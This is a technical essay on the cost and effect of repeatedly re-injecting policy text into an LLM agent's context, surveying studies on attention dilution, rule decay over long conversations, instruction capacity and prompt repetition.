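For recent models, task difficulty matters at least as much as input length. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several frontier models did well on inputs of 128,000 tokens, but with inputs of the same length they did much worse as the tasks became harder. The models tested included GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

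*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* did not test what happens when an agent's software adds unneeded text at every step. Its "padded" condition put all the operations into one prompt instead of spreading them over many turns, and it added no filler. The rate of decline hardly changed in that condition, but this does not show that extra text is harmless. The "compressed" condition shortened the history that the model could see, which may also have removed useful information. The experiment is good evidence against careless truncation.

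### What the copies cost

A retained policy adds up quickly. Suppose the policy has 800 tokens and the agent takes 40 steps. If the software adds a copy at each step and keeps them all, the last call contains 40 × 800 = 32,000 tokens of policy, or 16% of a 200,000-token window. The model also has to process the earlier copies again at every step. Call k contains k copies, so over n steps the total is

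800 · n(n + 1)/2

which comes to 656,000 tokens for n = 40. A single permanent copy costs 40 × 800 = 32,000 processed tokens over the same session, and so does one transient copy per step.

Prompt caching narrows the price difference, although billing rules vary between providers, as the programming site indepth.dev notes. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and every reusable token stays in the cache, each retained copy costs the full price once and a tenth of that at every later step. A transient copy at the end of the context never becomes part of the unchanged beginning that the provider can reuse, so it costs the full price each time.

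| Delivery | Policy tokens in the 40th call | Policy tokens processed in the session | Cost in full-price tokens, with caching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One permanent copy | 800 | 32,000 | 3,920 |
| One transient copy per step | 800 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| A retained copy at every step | 32,000 | 656,000 | 94,400 |

Retained copies cost 20.5 times as much as transient ones without caching, and about three times as much with it. Caching can also make deleting an old copy from the middle of the history expensive, because the provider then has to reprocess everything after it.

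Caching lowers the cost of repeated text but doesn't change what the model attends to. The cache stores the internal representations of earlier tokens, and the model still computes an attention score between each new token and every earlier one. Forty cached copies of a policy take the same share of attention as forty uncached ones, so a low bill doesn't show that the copies are harmless.

### One attention head, worked through

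The argument that copies draw attention away from a fresh instruction is easiest to follow in a single attention head, the usual name for one of a model's many attention operations. Suppose the fresh instruction has 60 tokens, each with a score of 4 and so an exponentiated score of e⁴, or about 54.6. Each policy copy has 800 tokens with a score of 2, or about 7.39 after exponentiation. The context also holds 20,000 other tokens, each with a score of 0 and so a value of 1. With c copies, the fresh instruction's share of the attention is

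60e⁴ / (60e⁴ + 800c·e² + 20,000)

With one copy, this is 3,276 / (3,276 + 5,911 + 20,000), or 11.2%.

| Copies of the policy | Share of the fresh instruction | Share of all policy copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11.2% | 20.3% |
| 5 | 6.2% | 55.9% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 71.7% |
| 20 | 2.3% | 83.6% |
| 40 | 1.3% | 91.0% |

Each instruction token still gets over seven times the weight of a policy token, but the policy gets more weight in total because it has many more tokens. If the software had added 31,200 tokens of ordinary text with a score of 0 instead of the other 39 copies, the instruction's share would be 5.4%, about four times its share with the copies. In this head, policy copies reduce the instruction's share more than other text of the same length does, but only because the example gives policy tokens a higher score.

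*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), a theoretical paper on how models learn from their input, gives a formula for the same effect. The influence of m padding tokens is about m·e^(−Δ), where Δ reflects how far attention favours the useful tokens over the padding. With Δ = 2, as in the example, 32,000 policy tokens weigh as much as 4,331 tokens of the fresh instruction, which has only 60. With Δ = 10, they would weigh as much as one or two.

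Because the result is so sensitive to that gap, the calculation illustrates the argument but isn't evidence for it. The scores are invented, and heads specialise. A head that tracks the user's latest request might give the request's tokens a score of 10 and everything else 0. The request would then get 98.5% of that head's attention with one copy of the policy and 96.2% with forty. In the original example, raising the instruction's score from 4 to about 6.3 would restore its share to 11.2% with all forty copies in place. A share of attention is also only an intermediate quantity, and a model might follow an instruction well on 1.3% of one head's attention.

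Measurements show that dilution can occur in real models. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to name the document in its context that answers a query. With 500 documents, the right one accounted for 91% of what attention passed on from the layer where the model selects its answer. With 10,000 documents, or roughly a million tokens, it accounted for 1%, and the model's accuracy had fallen from 95.8% to 0.2%.

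Part of that fall came from near-misses, which were more numerous in the larger collections. A conventional search model trained on the same data also fell, from 95.5% to 20.2% accuracy, even though it scores each document separately and so cannot be affected by dilution. Dilution is a good explanation for the rest. When Gollapudi and colleagues sharpened the attention scores in proportion to the logarithm of the number of documents, and let only the 256 most promising documents into the later layers, their model's accuracy recovered to about 20%. Even before those changes, individual attention heads sometimes found the right document when their combined ranking did not. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in the layer ranked the right document first for 33% of queries, compared with 6% for the combined ranking.

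Other researchers have reduced dilution through training or design. The fine-tuning method in *FocuSFT* (2026) raised the share of attention on the context's content to 41.4%, compared with 13.5% under standard fine-tuning. The standard attention formula gives every visible token some weight, however small. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces it with one that can give irrelevant tokens zero weight. In an attention head that uses this formula, forty ignored copies of a text would take no more attention than one.

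### Distractors or padding

The harm from policy copies therefore depends on how the model treats them. Copies it treats as irrelevant are padding and do as much harm as other text of the same length, while copies that resemble the information needed for the task are distractors and should do more.

A repeated copy of a policy can be padding or a distractor, depending on the instruction it competes with. In the made-up session, the user has written "change nothing yet, just tell me the cause". A policy on approving supplier orders is unrelated to that instruction and is probably padding. The rule against editing billing files is closer to a distractor, since it also concerns which files the agent may change and could suggest that it may edit the others. When the agent is about to edit a billing file, the copies of that rule are extra chances to find the right rule rather than distractors.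 Outdated copies are a worse problem. If the approval limit drops from $10,000 to $5,000 halfway through a session, twenty copies with the old limit resemble Chroma's distractor with the abandoned writing advice.

In recent models, same-topic distractors seem to reduce accuracy only modestly more than unrelated text of the same length. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) asked 270 questions about long documents. They added two or four other documents, either on the same topic or chosen at random, and matched the two sets in length. GPT-5-mini scored 76.3% with the source document alone, 74.8% with four random documents added, and 70.7% with four same-topic documents added. Its scores with random and same-topic documents differed significantly when the results for two and four added documents were pooled. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 showed no consistent difference. Each did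 slightly worse with same-topic documents at one set size and slightly better at the other.

Irrelevant text can also lower accuracy. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) tested models on Korean spelling questions, adding unrelated filler to bring the total context to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens. Some models handled every kind of filler, while others lost a lot of accuracy when the filler was in English.

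Actual policy text has done less harm than these results suggest. For *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The project's instruction file told the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with a particular comment. McMillan varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines by adding other typical project rules, and ran 50 sessions at each length. The agent's compliance did not detectably change, and the statistical analysis favoured "no effect" over an effect by at least ten to one. Even adding a second file that told the agent not to write such comments inside functions made no detectable difference.

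This is the best evidence that extra policy text can be harmless, but it covers an easy case. The rule was simple and unmistakable, the agent read it at the start of the session, and the extra lines were different rules, not copies. A file of 500 lines probably has well under 10,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for the forty copies. The study also had only a 70% chance of detecting a 10-point effect of file length.

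*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested two coding agents on 17 real tasks, over 288 runs, and found that the way the software supplied project instructions made no measurable difference to whether the agents solved the tasks. The data could rule out only effects larger than 10 to 15 points. The result is also weak evidence about whether agents follow instructions the user has just given, because an agent can ignore those and still write correct code.

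*Measuring What Persists* (2026), a small study, filled a Claude Sonnet model's context with up to about 280,000 tokens of neutral bureaucratic text and found that the model's behaviour shifted. The text was a single block, repeated. When the researchers later used varied text, they found no shift up to 150,000 tokens, and they concluded that repetition, not length, had caused the shift.

If that held up, it would be a reason to worry about retained copies of any kind, but the evidence is thin. The varied text stopped at 150,000 tokens, while the repeated text went on to 280,000. Every distance measured with the varied text also equalled √(ln 2) to eight decimal places, which is the maximum of the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If these were Jensen–Shannon distances, they were already at their limit and might not have shown a change. The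 repeated block was also not a policy, and the measured shift was in the model's general behaviour, not in whether it obeyed a new instruction.

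## Why agents stop following standing rules

The length of an instruction file made no detectable difference in McMillan's sessions, but developers who re-inject rules usually worry about how long the agent has been working. Repeating a rule is a natural remedy if the rule has lost influence because so much text has followed it. Repetition is less likely to help if the model could never follow that many rules at once, or if it is copying its own earlier mistakes.

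### Possible causes and their signs

At least five things can lead an agent to break a rule that nobody has withdrawn.

| Cause | Sign that points to it |
| --- | --- |
| Distance from the rule and competition from other text | Adding neutral text makes breaches more frequent, even when the number of steps and the model's earlier answers stay the same |
| Too many rules | The model breaks rules in its very first answer, and removing other rules helps |
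| Errors that compound over steps | The breach rate per step stays flat, but fewer and fewer sessions remain free of breaches |
| Imitation of the model's own earlier output | Breaches follow earlier breaches, and replacing those with compliant output restores compliance |
| A rule no longer present | Breaches begin abruptly after the software has shortened the history, and the logged context does not contain the rule |

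A designer should first check a log of the context to see whether the rule was still there. Telling the other causes apart requires experiments, because they can produce very similar compliance curves.

Suppose an agent keeps a rule at 99% of its steps and this rate never changes. The chance of a session without a breach is 0.99^t after t steps, which is 78% for 25 steps and 37% for 100. Anyone who counts only sessions with a breach would think the rule was wearing off, though it has the same force at step 100 as at step 1. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around. If each step succeeds with probability p and one error ruins the task, the number of steps an agent can complete with probability s is

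H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 99% reliable at each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a failure, and raising its reliability to 99.9% extends that to 693 steps. Small differences in how reliably a model follows a rule therefore matter a great deal in long sessions.

Compliance per step can also fall because a model imitates its own earlier violations. Suppose a model breaks a rule at 2% of steps while its history is clean, and at 50% of steps once it has broken the rule before. Averaged over many sessions, compliance is 94% at step 5, 80% at step 25 and 68% at step 50. Average compliance declines smoothly in this example even though the distance between the rule and the current step has no effect.

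### Eight formatting rules over 25 turns

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had pairs of chatbots talk to each other, each with its own instructions. LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted away from their instructions within eight rounds. The researchers attributed this partly to attention, which gave the instructions less weight as the conversation grew. The chatbots could also see their own drifting replies, so imitation may have contributed. Both models are now long out of date.

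*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 12 models and 4,416 trials. In each trial, a model helped a software team investigate a failed connection. At the second turn, the user told it to read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three required the model to begin every response with "STATUS:", end it with an audit mark, and include the incident's ID. The other five prohibited bullet points, headers, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". After a few scripted questions, the user kept asking the model to continue. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checked the report against the rules.

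Gamage recorded compliance with each rule separately for only four of the models. The table gives some of these results for trials with no extra text. Each figure is based on 30 trials (28 for Gemma at turn 20).

| Model and rule | Turn 5 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 20 | 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large 3, no bullet points | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| Mistral Large 3, no code blocks | 100% | 93% | 73% | 77% | 80% | 53% |
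| Mistral Large 3, include the ID | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5, no bullet points | 60% | 37% | 30% | 27% | 20% | 10% |
| Qwen 3.5, end with the audit mark | 47% | 23% | 40% | 40% | 43% | 33% |
| Nemotron 120B, no bullet points | 77% | 43% | 43% | 60% | 50% | 63% |
| Gemma 4 31B, no bullet points | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The fall in Mistral Large 3 is far too large to be due to chance, and the rule was in the context the whole time. But not every model declined. Gemma 4 kept every rule in these trials and broke one in only two of the trials with extra text. For some models, Gamage recorded only whether a report broke any rule. Of these, Llama 3.3 70B broke at least one rule in 3% of reports at turn 5 and 47% at turn 25, while GPT-4.1 had no clear trend. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every report, even at turn 5, so its problem cannot have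 started with a long conversation.

Gamage's results support the conclusion that prohibitions decay while requirements persist, but only for some rules. Mistral Large 3 kept the bans on headers, the first person and "however" in at least 87% of reports at every depth, whereas Qwen 3.5 left out the required audit mark more than half the time from the start. The two prohibitions that Mistral clearly followed less over time were those on bullet points and code blocks, which chat models tend to use in long technical reports. Perhaps rules fail when they go against a strong habit, whether they forbid something or require it. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an experiment by Mittal in which models had to do a second task at the same time. Compliance fell most for requirements about the end of the answer and hardly at all for prohibitions, which is the opposite of Gamage's pattern.

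There are other reasons not to apply the figures to an agent's real policy. The paper describes the rules as system-prompt instructions, which models learn to give more weight, but the model received them as the contents of a file. Gamage also did not adjust for report length. A report at turn 25 can draw on a longer investigation, so it may be longer and have more places where a bullet point could appear. It is also untested, as Gamage acknowledges, whether a ban on disclosing passwords decays like a ban on bullet points.

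### The "safe turn depth"

Gamage condenses the decline into a "safe turn depth", the turn at which compliance with the bullet-point rule drops below 50%. To find it, one draws a straight line between the measurements on either side. Mistral Large 3 complied in 16 of 30 reports at turn 10 (53.3%) and 11 of 30 at turn 13 (36.7%), so the depth is

10 + (53.3 − 50) / (53.3 − 36.7) × 3 = 10.6

By the paper's definition, this figure should come from the trials in which Gamage added descriptions of extra tools to the context. Mistral's two percentages are the same with and without those descriptions, so its depth of 10.6 can be calculated from either set of trials. Qwen 3.5's depth of 7.1 can be calculated only from the trials without them. With them, Qwen's compliance was already down to 10% at turn 5 and never reached 50%.

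"Safe turn depth" is a misleading name, because half of the reports break the rule at that point. Mistral's compliance was only 73% at the shallowest depth tested, so it has no safe depth for a designer who wants 90%. The depth estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.0 to 16.7 turns. Gamage recommends repeating the rules before the safe turn depth, but no trial in the study repeated them.

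### Token volume or content

To find out why compliance falls, Gamage ran each model with three basic tools and again with extra descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, which added about 10,000 tokens. Gamage also ran two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, with descriptions of 20 monitoring tools. These descriptions were similar in structure and slightly longer but unrelated to cloud operations.

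The paper draws two conclusions from this that are hard to reconcile. In a regression over about 4,000 trials, the number of tokens in the context predicted breaches, while the number of turns did not. Gamage therefore treats the safe turn depth as a stand-in for a token limit. But in the two models tested with neutral descriptions, most of the harm came from the topic of the extra text, so the cloud tools acted more as distractors, in the terms used for Chroma's experiments, than as padding. The neutral text was longer than the cloud text and should have done at least as much harm if length alone were responsible, but it accounted for 38% of the effect in Gemini and none in Llama.

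Mistral's figures don't fit a token limit well either. At turn 5, the extra 10,000 tokens came with a drop in compliance from 73% to 50%, which could just about be chance with 30 trials each. From turn 10 on, they made almost no difference:

| Mistral Large 3, no bullet points | Turn 5 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 20 | 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without extra tool descriptions | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
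| With about 10,000 extra tokens | 50% | 53% | 37% | 43% | 33% | 20% |

Part of the explanation may be that agent software often sends the descriptions before the conversation, as Codex does. Descriptions placed there compete with the policy for attention but add no distance between the policy and the report. Gamage could not inspect the models' attention and presents dilution as a hypothesis that fits the data, but other hypotheses remain.

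### Copying earlier mistakes

Imitation is a serious competing explanation. When a model begins a response with "STATUS:", it leaves an example for the next response. Avoiding bullet points leaves no comparable example, but using one leaves an example of breaking the rule. A model that tends to imitate its earlier answers would therefore keep including the ID and, after one slip, keep using bullet points.

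Gamage acknowledges this but argues that copying cannot be the full explanation, because some requirements were unstable even though the model could have copied its own compliant answers. That argument is weak, because a model that forgot the audit mark in its first answers would have bad examples to copy, and copying them would keep compliance low, as in Qwen 3.5. A better test, which Gamage leaves to future work, would give the model a long history in which every earlier answer follows the rules. The published data record compliance at every turn, so other researchers could already compare reports that come after a fully compliant history with reports that come after an earlier breach.

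Sinha and colleagues ran this kind of test on arithmetic. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each short word. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones, making a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model correctly updated its previous total, so an early error did not automatically make later steps wrong.

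Even when the history contained no errors, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the length of the context reduced their accuracy. Their accuracy fell further as the number of errors in the history increased. Larger models mostly overcame the effect of length. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they also became less accurate as the researchers added more errors. Asking models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

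Reasoning before each answer stopped models from repeating their earlier mistakes. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were right or all wrong, and the researchers found that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. This makes imitation a less likely explanation for rule-breaking in today's agents, most of which reason, but arithmetic is a favourable test for reasoning. A model can recompute a sum without looking at its earlier answers, but to notice that a bullet point is forbidden, it has to recall a rule that the current request doesn't mention.

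In *Rhea*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) blame a combination of three processes: earlier errors spread, the model's own wordy replies crowd out the user's instructions, and attention drifts to whatever is relevant at the moment. Their system keeps standing instructions word for word at the start of the context and compresses the model's replies. With Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, it raised scores on multi-turn conversation tests by about one point out of ten. Compressing a reply removes both text and an example the model could copy, so the gain doesn't show whether the harm came from the amount of text or from the example.

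### Rules in 50-turn conversations

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, tested rules closer to what users ask for. They collected 1,446 of them from real conversations, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and left out those that models follow without being asked. Simulated users then put 50 everyday questions to each of 11 models, and another model judged whether every answer followed all the rules in force. Accuracy fell in every arrangement:

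| How the rules arrived | Average drop from turn 1 to turn 50 | Drop for the best model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One rule at the start | 26% | 11% |
| Three rules at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One rule at the start, two more added later | 63% | 40% |
| A random mixture of additions and replacements | 27% | 9% |

The best model was Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The drops of 11% and 40% in the paper's abstract match this model's results and understate the average drop.

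The 63% may partly reflect a harder task at turn 50 than at turn 1, because these conversations started with one rule and ended with three. But after the third rule was added, models did worse than in conversations that began with all three, even though the rules were on average more recent. If distance from the rules were the only cause, models would have done better. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have trouble retaining the earlier rules or combining them with the new ones. Models could also be imitating their earlier answers, which don't follow the new rule.

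The conversations in which the user replaced the rule are the most informative about re-injection. The user gave a new rule every five or ten turns, and accuracy returned to about its turn-1 level each time, even with forty turns of accumulated history. After each replacement, though, accuracy fell faster than it had at the start of the conversation. A long history seems to reduce how long models follow a new rule more than how well they follow it at first. The history consisted of ordinary questions and answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether models would follow a new instruction equally well after forty copies of a policy.

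Some of the decline may have happened simply because the software dropped the oldest part of a conversation that outgrew the model's context window, and that part could include a rule from the first turn. In the random mixture, however, every active rule had arrived within the previous 15 turns, and average accuracy still fell by 27%. The judge also made mistakes, rejecting 11.5% of the answers that other models had written specifically to comply with a rule. If its errors were independent, a perfect answer would pass all three rules only about 69% of the time. These errors lower three-rule scores from the first turn on, but they do not explain why the scores keep falling.

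### How many rules a model can keep

A model may also break a rule because it has too many to keep track of, even if they are all recent. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test in which a model writes a business report that must include between 10 and 500 specified words. With 500 words, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. Some reasoning models were almost perfect up to 150 words or more and then declined, GPT-4.1 declined steadily, and GPT-4o dropped quickly and levelled off. Models favoured words early in the list most strongly when there were 150 to 200 words, and missed words throughout the list when there were more than 300.

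Those limits are out of date. In May 2026, Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* repeated the test with newer models, and they included all 500 required words. When the list grew to 5,000 words, GPT-5.5 still included about 99% of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at around 750 and omitted nearly half when given 2,000. Arize sells software for monitoring agents and encourages developers to write long instruction files, but it published its code and data.

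Including a word is about the easiest rule to follow, and models do much worse with harder ones. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked models to write a short essay that followed between 10 and 160 rules. These covered its length, number of paragraphs, first word and last sentence, as well as words to include or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 kept every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. The other four models also scored at or near zero with 80 rules.

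The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Arize measured the share of rules kept, while Eliav counted the essays that broke no rules. If a model keeps each of N rules independently with probability r, it keeps them all with probability r^N. On that assumption, Claude Sonnet 5's scores imply that it kept each rule 99.4% of the time with 10 rules, 98.6% with 20 and 96.5% with 40. Had the rate stayed at 99.4%, about 78% of the essays with 40 rules would still have been flawless, so multiplication explains only the smaller part of the fall to 24%. The larger part comes from the model keeping each rule less reliably as the list grows. An agent with 40 rules could therefore keep 96.5% of them on average and still break at least one in about three out of four answers.

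Rules can also conflict with each other. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, found that tension and conflict between instructions was an important reason compliance fell as they added more, even with ten or fewer. For example, a short word limit leaves little room for a long list of required words. A reminder is useless in such a case, because the model cannot satisfy all the rules however well it attends to them.

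Kutomanov tried to remove all such conflicts. Each rule tells GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to replace one particular word with another in a meaningless text. No rule affects any other, and a program can check every replacement. From 642,430 replacements, Kutomanov estimated that the model can follow 37 or 38 rules at once with 95% accuracy. If every word in the text needs replacing, the number falls to 18 or 19.

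How often the rules apply can matter more than how many there are. With eight rules, the model got about half of the replacements right in a text made of only eight different words, but almost all of them right in a longer text with 64 different words. A rule about a rare event, such as an order above $10,000, may burden the model less than one that governs every sentence.

Compliance also fell within a single answer. Deep into the answer, each doubling of the distance from the start cut the odds of a correct replacement by a factor of about 14. If the model got 99% right at one point, it would get about 87% right twice as far in. An agent writing a long report can therefore become less reliable at following rules even without a long conversation beforehand, which is another reason to find out how long the reports in Gamage's trials were.

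None of these studies counted repeated copies of a rule. A ten-rule policy that appears forty times in the context still contains only ten distinct rules. A model might treat the copies as a single set, in which case limits on the number of rules would not apply to re-injection. Those limits do matter when a designer uses reminders to add new rules or leaves outdated versions in the history.

### Long tasks and shortened histories

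*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* is the main evidence against the idea that old text weakens rules and that shortening the history should therefore help. In three of its tasks, the model had to keep account balances, follow a variable through a series of assignments, or apply a sequence of edits to a short string. Each time the number of operations doubled, the log-odds of success fell by 0.44 with the full history and by 0.69 with a shortened one. This means each doubling cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and by half with the shortened one.

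*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* also found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third, which suggests that errors led to further errors. In a task with account balances, one wrong balance can make every later step wrong.

However, the experiment is weak evidence against deleting duplicate copies of a rule. It removed the agent's own working record, whereas a duplicate of a policy contains nothing that the remaining copy lacks. The nine models were also old and included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. In a separate test by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 could add up more than 2,100 dictionary values in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy, so errors now build up much later.

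Sinha and colleagues also found that removing earlier turns helped, at least for models that did not reason before answering. The difference probably lies in what the task needs from the past. Their running total is

new total = previous total + value of the current word

so the latest total is all the model needs from its earlier answers, and the older ones can only mislead it. An agent that repairs software may need to know which fixes it has already tried.

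The same distinction applies to rules. To obey "never edit files in the billing folder", an agent needs the rule and the name of the file it is about to change. To obey "spend no more than $10,000 in total", it also needs to know what it has spent so far, and a reminder of the limit would not correct a wrong total. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) suggests that such running totals are fragile. Blocks of inserted text did far more harm to a counter that the model wrote down and read back at every step than to its handling of the current item.

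Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, had four large open models answer difficult questions by searching the web or a fixed collection of documents. As the searches grew longer, the models more often gave up or offered a wrong answer that they admitted was uncertain, long before their context windows were full. This happened even on questions that the same model usually answered correctly in other attempts.

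Length was only part of the reason. Xia and colleagues had another model label each step as progress or as a repeated failure. In a detailed analysis of one model, GLM-4.7, searches of similar length were more likely to end badly if a larger share of their steps had failed. Hard questions cause both failed steps and bad endings, so this comparison alone cannot show that a record of failure discourages further searching. Telling the model to continue made almost no difference to the share of searches that ended in one of these ways, which went from 58.2% to 57.8% on one benchmark. The models may well have obeyed and searched a little more before giving up again, so this is not evidence that they ignored a fresh instruction.

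Changing the context had a much larger effect. When the software summarised the history each time it reached a set length, GLM-4.7's accuracy on that benchmark rose from 33.8% to 49.0%, and only 1.4% of searches ended with the model giving up or guessing wrongly. Some of that gain came from extra work, since the average number of tool calls rose from 28 to 63. The agent now ended 41.6% of searches without an answer, presumably in most cases because it had used up its 100 allowed turns.

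## When repeating a rule helps

Telling GLM-4.7 to keep searching did little, but other experiments have found large gains from giving a model the same text twice. These experiments are the best argument for re-injection. In most of them, the repeated text was short, and the researchers measured whether the model used that text better but not how well it followed its other instructions.

### Why a second copy can help

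In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave models the same prompt twice in a single message. They ran seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on ten tests, from school science questions to two list tasks of their own. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, repetition significantly raised accuracy in 47 of the 70 combinations of model and test and significantly lowered it in none. The threshold for significance was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance would have produced only three or four significant gains and about as many significant losses.

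One of the list tasks was to give the 25th of 50 names. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite got this right 21% of the time with one copy of the prompt and 97% with two. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the gain came from the content of the second copy. A third copy made little difference on most tests but often helped a lot on the two list tasks.

Repetition probably helps because a token can draw only on earlier tokens, which also explains Liu and colleagues' key-value results. If the question comes after the names, the model processes the names without access to the question, so it has no information that the 25th will matter. It processes the second copy of the names with access to the question from the first copy. The gains on multiple-choice tests were larger when the answer options came before the question, as expected if this explanation is right.

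A standing rule could benefit in a similar way. The model processes the billing rule at the top of the context before it has seen any request or file name. When it processes a copy placed after the latest tool result, it can use all of that information, which may make it easier to connect the rule with the file that the agent is about to edit. This is an inference, because Leviathan and colleagues left multi-turn conversations to future work. They also repeated the whole prompt, which kept its parts in the same proportion, whereas re-injection repeats the policy but not the user's request.

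Reasoning removes most of the benefit of repetition. When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, repetition helped in 5 of 28 comparisons, hurt in 1 and made no significant difference in 22. They had expected this, since models often begin their reasoning by restating the question. Most agents now reason before they act, so they probably gain less from plain repetition. But a model that restates the user's request doesn't necessarily restate a rule from 50 steps earlier.

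### Restating rules at the end of the input

*MMMT-IF* (Epstein, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models follow rules that accumulate over a conversation. It used 71 conversations about images, each up to 20 turns long. Between questions, the user added up to six formatting rules for all later answers, such as starting every sentence with the letter S. A program checked the answers. On average, models followed 81% of the rules at the first turn and 64% at the twentieth.

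The researchers then listed all the rules given so far at the end of the input, while leaving the originals in place:

| Model | Rules followed, originals only | With all rules listed again at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.3% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 85.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.1% | 97.4% |

The paper reports an average gain of 22.3 points. Newer models have since replaced all three models, but the result shows that a model can fail to apply a rule it is able to follow. The list may have helped both by moving the rules to the end and by gathering them from many turns. An agent's policy is usually in one place already, so repeating it might help less. The score didn't measure whether the model answered the question correctly, so the experiment can't show whether the list made the answers worse.

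*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) reports a similar recovery, but its main comparison is flawed. Three models (o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B) had to write a text that followed a formatting rule. They followed the rule 86% to 89% of the time when they had no other task. Compliance fell to between 67% and 88% when Mittal added another task, such as several maths problems or an article to summarise. In a version with a reminder, compliance was between 90% and 100%.

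The reminder version had a heading in capitals above the rule and ended with a sentence telling the model to follow all the formatting instructions above. It did not repeat the rule, although Kutomanov suggests otherwise in a summary of the study. It also left out the original writing task, so the model had one task instead of two. With a single maths problem, for example, responses averaged 317 tokens with the reminder and 624 without it. A common failure was following the rule in the first task but not the second, which could hardly happen with only one task.

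Mittal's other experiment is a fairer test because only the closing reminder changed. The prompts contained one, two, three or five rules and up to three maths problems. The reminder raised the share of answers that followed every rule by 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. Each combination had ten prompts, and the results ranged from a gain of 30 points to a loss of 30, so even these averages are uncertain. A general reminder that points back to several rules seems to help only a little.

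Rules can also make a model worse at the task itself. The three models' success rates on single maths problems were 3 to 11 points lower with a formatting rule and a reminder than with neither. Mittal's figures don't separate the effect of the rule from that of the reminder.

### A rule in every message

Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, come closest to testing retained copies. They built conversations of 10, 25 and 50 turns from ready-made questions and answers, and added to each one of 28 rules, such as "Respond in one sentence" or a ban on the letter "y". The rule appeared in only the first user message or in every user message. A program checked whether the model's reply to the last message followed the rule.

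The researchers also varied the earlier replies, either leaving them unchanged, rewriting them all to follow the rule, or rewriting them all to break it. The table shows compliance averaged over the three lengths, first with the rule stated once and then with the rule in every message.

| Model | Earlier replies unchanged | Earlier replies all follow the rule | Earlier replies all break the rule |
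| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B | 37% → 37% | 66% → 64% | 14% → 11% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 64% → 70% | 70% → 74% | 48% → 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 42% → 53% | 68% → 85% | 21% → 34% |
| Llama 3 70B | 55% → 66% | 81% → 90% | 35% → 53% |

Repetition helped three of the four models, by 3 to 18 points, but the model's earlier replies usually mattered more than repetition. Llama 3 70B followed the rule 81% of the time when it was stated once and the earlier replies had complied, but only 53% of the time when every message stated it and the earlier replies had broken it. This supports the idea that models imitate their own earlier output. It also suggests that designers should start reminders before an agent has repeatedly broken the rule.

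The experiment doesn't show that the old copies helped, because the rule was in every message and the copy in the last one might have produced the whole gain. Robinette and colleagues did not test a version with the rule in only the first and last messages. Their rules were no more than a sentence or two long, and even the 50-turn conversations averaged under 5,000 tokens, so forty copies of an 800-token policy would be a much larger load. The models date from 2024, and none of the tests added a newer instruction that the copies might have weakened.

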